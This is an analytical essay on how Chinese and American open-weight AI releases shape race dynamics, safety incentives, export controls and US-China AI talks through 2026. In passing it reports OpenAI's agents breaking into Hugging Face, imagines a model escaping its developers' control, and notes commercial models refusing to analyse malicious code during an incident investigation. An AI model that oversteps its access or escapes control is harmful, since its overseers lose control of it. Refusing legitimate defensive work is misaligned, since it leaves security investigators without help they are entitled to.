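A government that has drawn a conclusion from a rival's release may respond by spending more, taking more risks, tightening export controls or asking for talks. More accurate knowledge of a rival does not always lead to a safer response.

### When it helps to know a rival's strength

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, imagine two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability *x*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The probability that state 1 wins is

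e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small advantage in performance matters. Two states that perform equally well each have a 50% chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance rises to 52% when *m* is 1 and 73% when *m* is 10.

The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − η, where η is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, a state finds its rival's success only slightly better than a disaster.

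The answer is easiest to calculate when even the slightest advantage decides the race. If each state knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), where η is enmity. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies these formulas to a leader with a capability of 1.4, when μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9.

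| Rival's capability | Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, capabilities private | Chance of disaster, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 26% | 0% |
| 1.31 | 0.09 | 26% | 90% |

A strong state that does not know how capable its rival is assumes it is probably well ahead and uses some of its lead to be safer. If it learns that the rival is far behind, it can be fully careful, but if it learns that the rival is close, it gives up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

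For less decisive races, Emery-Xu and colleagues used a computer to average over all possible pairs of states. With the same μ and enmity, public information was riskier than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer below that. Cutting corners wins little in a less decisive race, so the main effect of openness is to show weak states how far behind they are, which stops them from gambling out of ignorance.

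The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the real Soviet number might have prevented the build-up. But Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and it pushed Washington to speed up its own programme.

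R1 was more like Sputnik than Khrushchev's boast, because foreigners could check it. But these cases illustrate the theory and don't test it. Domestic politics also drove the American missile build-up; John F. Kennedy campaigned on a supposed "missile gap" in 1960.

### When the technology spreads too

Disclosure in this game changes only what the states believe, but publishing weights can also change what they can do. If the leader in the table publishes its best model and this raises the weaker rival's capability from 0.5 to 1.31, the leader's advantage shrinks to 0.09 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 90%.

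When the trailing state releases a model, the leading state gains little from the weights because it already has something better. It mostly learns how close its rival is. Chinese releases have so far affected the United States mainly in this way, though they have given other countries and criminals abilities they lacked.

In one extension of the game, the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. This fits open-weight models, because people can do harm with a model that is not the world's best. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If the two states' safety counts equally and enmity is 0.9, a state that doesn't know its own capability will choose only 55% as much safety as in the original game, unless it was already well above what it needed to be fully safe.

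*The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which a leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Open weights are useless for such a bargain because the leader cannot withhold them from a state that refuses the terms or cheats. API access would work better.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

A developer can also reveal its progress by warning about a danger. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) considers a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders prevent an accident, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often.

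In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with proof that the danger is real are advanced. The competitor gains 10 by accelerating against an advanced laboratory and nothing against any other. Accelerating also takes 3 off its payoff, plus another 3 for accident risk once it knows that the danger is real. If every laboratory with proof issued a warning, the competitor would always accelerate, because its expected net gain would be 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1.

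Advanced laboratories lose more when a competitor accelerates to catch them, so they are less likely to warn others about what they find. When issuing a warning is worth 4 to a laboratory, 18% of advanced laboratories and 28% of the others issue one. A laboratory that issues a warning then has a 60% chance of being advanced. At that probability, the competitor expects neither to gain nor to lose by accelerating, and it accelerates after 61% of warnings. The warnings still reduce accidents overall. But if a subsidy raises the value of issuing a warning to 7, the competitor accelerates after every warning, and the warnings cause more accidents than they prevent.

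Ding also cites a case in which news of progress sped up a competitor. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. Both sides were American, but rumours of a Chinese breakthrough could presumably have had the same effect.

The example leaves out direct evidence of capability, which open weights provide. After Z.ai warned about GLM-5.3 and then released its weights, a competitor could test the model instead of guessing. On Ding's numbers, a competitor that knew the laboratory was advanced would always accelerate, because it would gain 10 − 6 = 4, while one that knew the laboratory was not advanced would never accelerate, because it would lose 6. Releasing the weights therefore makes the response more certain, but whether the competitor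 accelerates depends on how advanced the model turns out to be. The release also gives defenders a model they can use, in addition to the warning.

### Washington after R1

On 27 January 2025, the day of Nvidia's record loss, President Trump told House Republicans in Florida that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also said cheaper AI was good because American companies could spend less and get the same result.

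OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote that the company would bring forward some releases. OpenAI launched a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1's release, that o3-mini would be out in a couple of weeks, so its launch is not clear evidence that one release sped up another.

People disagreed most sharply about export controls on chips. Days after R1's release, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay that the controls now mattered even more. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, arguing that they had driven Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both men had a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia sells chips to China.

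Amodei argued that cheaper training does not make chips less valuable. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, a country with 20 times as many chips as its rival can still do 20 times as much. This is a good argument if the aim is to stay ahead, but a weaker one if the aim is to keep China from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, because a more efficient method lets China get there with the chips it has.

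R1 could not settle whether US export controls on chips were working. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, so the model was a poor test of the stricter rules. R1's weights also do not show how good it would have been if DeepSeek had been able to buy any chips it wanted.

The argument continued as Chinese models improved. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* takes the releases as proof that export controls can no longer decide who leads in AI, but accepts that the controls still impose costs and delays. In April 2025, after R1's release, the US administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In July it agreed to allow the sales again.

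### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

Four days after Trump's remarks, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy was not the top priority.

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that August, it said they would help smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford closed models or needed to run AI on their own machines. Altman also said he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. Later that month he told CNBC that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was one of the reasons for the release.

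Altman's account is unusually good evidence that one country's releases led to another's, because he made the decision and said what prompted it. It is not conclusive, because the White House had just endorsed open models, which gave Altman a reason to present the release as a contribution to national competition. Meta's Llama models had also put pressure on OpenAI before R1 appeared.

OpenAI remained cautious despite competition in July 2025, when it postponed the release of its open model to run more safety tests even though Chinese companies were publishing new models that month. A few weeks' delay mattered less in this case because OpenAI was competing for users of open models rather than racing to build the strongest model.

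### Opposite readings of Kimi K3

In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, a Brookings Institution podcast, Kyle Chan (2026) said that K3 looked almost as good as the best American models, and concluded that the gap was much smaller than people had thought. He said many had expected China to need months or more than a year to match Anthropic's Mythos, but now that "might be around the corner."

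A week earlier, American and British government testers had found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already treated CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models as proof of American dominance, and had called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Officials could have used K3's cyber scores to support Lutnick's view or its general rankings to support Chan's.

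The disagreement arises partly because the government tests measured how well K3 could hack in July, whereas Chan was predicting what Chinese developers would do next. His prediction held up fairly well. By August, according to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at exploiting flaws as Mythos Preview, though Anthropic had the stronger Mythos 5 by then.

K3 also divided people over how Chinese developers had come so far. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model, while Chan argued that the gap was too narrow for copying alone to explain. American companies could slow China by guarding their APIs if Kratsios is right, but this would achieve much less if Chan is right.

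Robert Jervis, who introduced the idea of an index, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. This was easy to do with K3 and R1, because each release proved something about capability but didn't settle what had caused it or what would follow. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. For example, Beijing might support open models to protect itself against American chip controls, and Washington might see this as an attack on American companies.

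More public information may not stop rival states from misjudging each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators thought that people who see only public information are likely to have a limited or mistaken view of a race, and found that deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. Role-playing is weak evidence of how real governments behave, but a government that judges a rival by its published models is also relying on public information and could be misled in the same way.

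### Banning or labelling Chinese models

R1 prompted governments including those of Texas, New York, Australia and Taiwan to bar DeepSeek from official devices or public agencies in early 2025. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning all AI imports from China, and in June members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies.

A ban on DeepSeek's app keeps users' data from going to servers in China. That reason does not apply to weights that an American company runs on its own computers, although the model could still have biases, weak safeguards or hidden flaws. A ban on the weights would also be hard to enforce, because people already have copies.

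Banning Chinese open-weight models would also hurt American security in some ways. According to *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Labelling would be a milder measure that let a hospital or defence contractor see that a product ran on a Chinese model and decide whether to accept it. But a model's origin can be hard to trace, since developers have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, by Just Security's count. Origin is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

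Some Americans have proposed restricting open releases by American developers instead. Just Security objects that this would send users to Chinese models without slowing China. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point to Hall, arguing that malicious actors would get comparable models elsewhere. The objection is strongest for abilities that Chinese open models already have. It does not justify publishing an American model that is much better at hacking than any of them.

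### How open models could calm a rivalry

The missile race suggests that releases could help calm a rivalry, because a government that can test a rival's models has less need to plan around boasts and rumours. If CAISI finds that K3 usually fails to complete a network attack, American planners don't have to assume that every Chinese model can complete one.

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, who study AI governance, argue in The Wire China that open weights are an unusually practical subject for cooperation between the United States and China, because researchers in either country can inspect the same model without trusting its developer. Both governments say they want open models to thrive, and both would suffer if criminals used one to cause a disaster.

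Loke and Casper point out that China and the United States already do some of this work separately. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to check more carefully for security flaws, and a think tank with government ties has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI tests Chinese models. Loke and Casper suggest that a small technical group could start by comparing concerns and methods, and later agree on standards for high-risk models.

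The proposal would work best for setting common tests. If American and Chinese engineers ran the same model on the same tasks and got different results, they could find out why. It would do less to ease fears of a hidden lead, since neither side would have to show its private models. Loke and Casper also warn that either government could use safety standards as a weapon, for instance by writing them so that only the other country's models fail.

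Accurate information would not always calm the race either. American developers could be more cautious if joint tests showed that China was well behind, but they might become less cautious if the tests showed that it was about to catch up.

### The talks of September 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, though as far as the public record shows, open models are not the main reason. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept chip controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

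Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it called "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), China's foreign ministry confirmed the incident channel and a dialogue in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

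In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be close to what Loke and Casper proposed, but Bessent did not limit the sharing to open models.

Two sources connect the talks to open weights, but neither shows that a release caused the talks. Loke and Casper cite American media reports, which neither government had confirmed, that Trump and Xi were due to discuss misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors when they met in Beijing in May. Hall, writing just before the September meeting, described the spread of Chinese open models as a problem facing both leaders. The published accounts of what they agreed do not mention open weights.

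Ding's work suggests why governments may hesitate to use the alert channel between the United States and China. In his example, letting laboratories warn defenders confidentially cuts the chance that a public warning will speed up a competitor, from 61% to 8%. This works because the competitor cannot see the confidential reports, whereas the alert channel sends the warning straight to the competitor. If Washington reported that a secret model had escaped its developers' control, Beijing would also learn that the model existed. An incident involving published weights would be easier to report, because both governments would already have the model.

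### Telling causes from coincidences

The two countries have kept talking while competition has toughened. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. After the meeting, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that used AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

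The new chip controls came amid a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, so they may not have been a response to K3 and GLM-5.3 alone. The alert channel also has several possible causes. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Either event could have convinced officials that they needed a way to warn each other, even if no Chinese company had ever published a model.

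Much of what looks like an American reaction to DeepSeek's R1 was already under way. The Biden administration's last chip controls came before the model's release, and Stargate was announced too soon afterwards to have been a response. On 24 January 2025, before the market fell, Meta said it would spend up to $65 billion that year, largely on AI.

Ding recommends comparing a competitor's actions after a disclosure with its earlier schedule. By that test, o3-mini is poor evidence that R1 sped up OpenAI, because Altman had given o3-mini's approximate release date before R1 came out. The gpt-oss release is better evidence of a reaction, because OpenAI had not released the weights of a large language model since 2019 and Altman named Chinese competition as a reason for doing so again.

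The effect on safety is even harder to measure. Trump said around the September summit that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead, the kind of trade-off Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. But OpenAI paused some training for safety reasons that autumn, even though GLM-5.3 had just shown how quickly a Chinese developer could improve. A researcher would need American companies' private internal plans from before 16 July to find out whether K3 made them train faster or test less.
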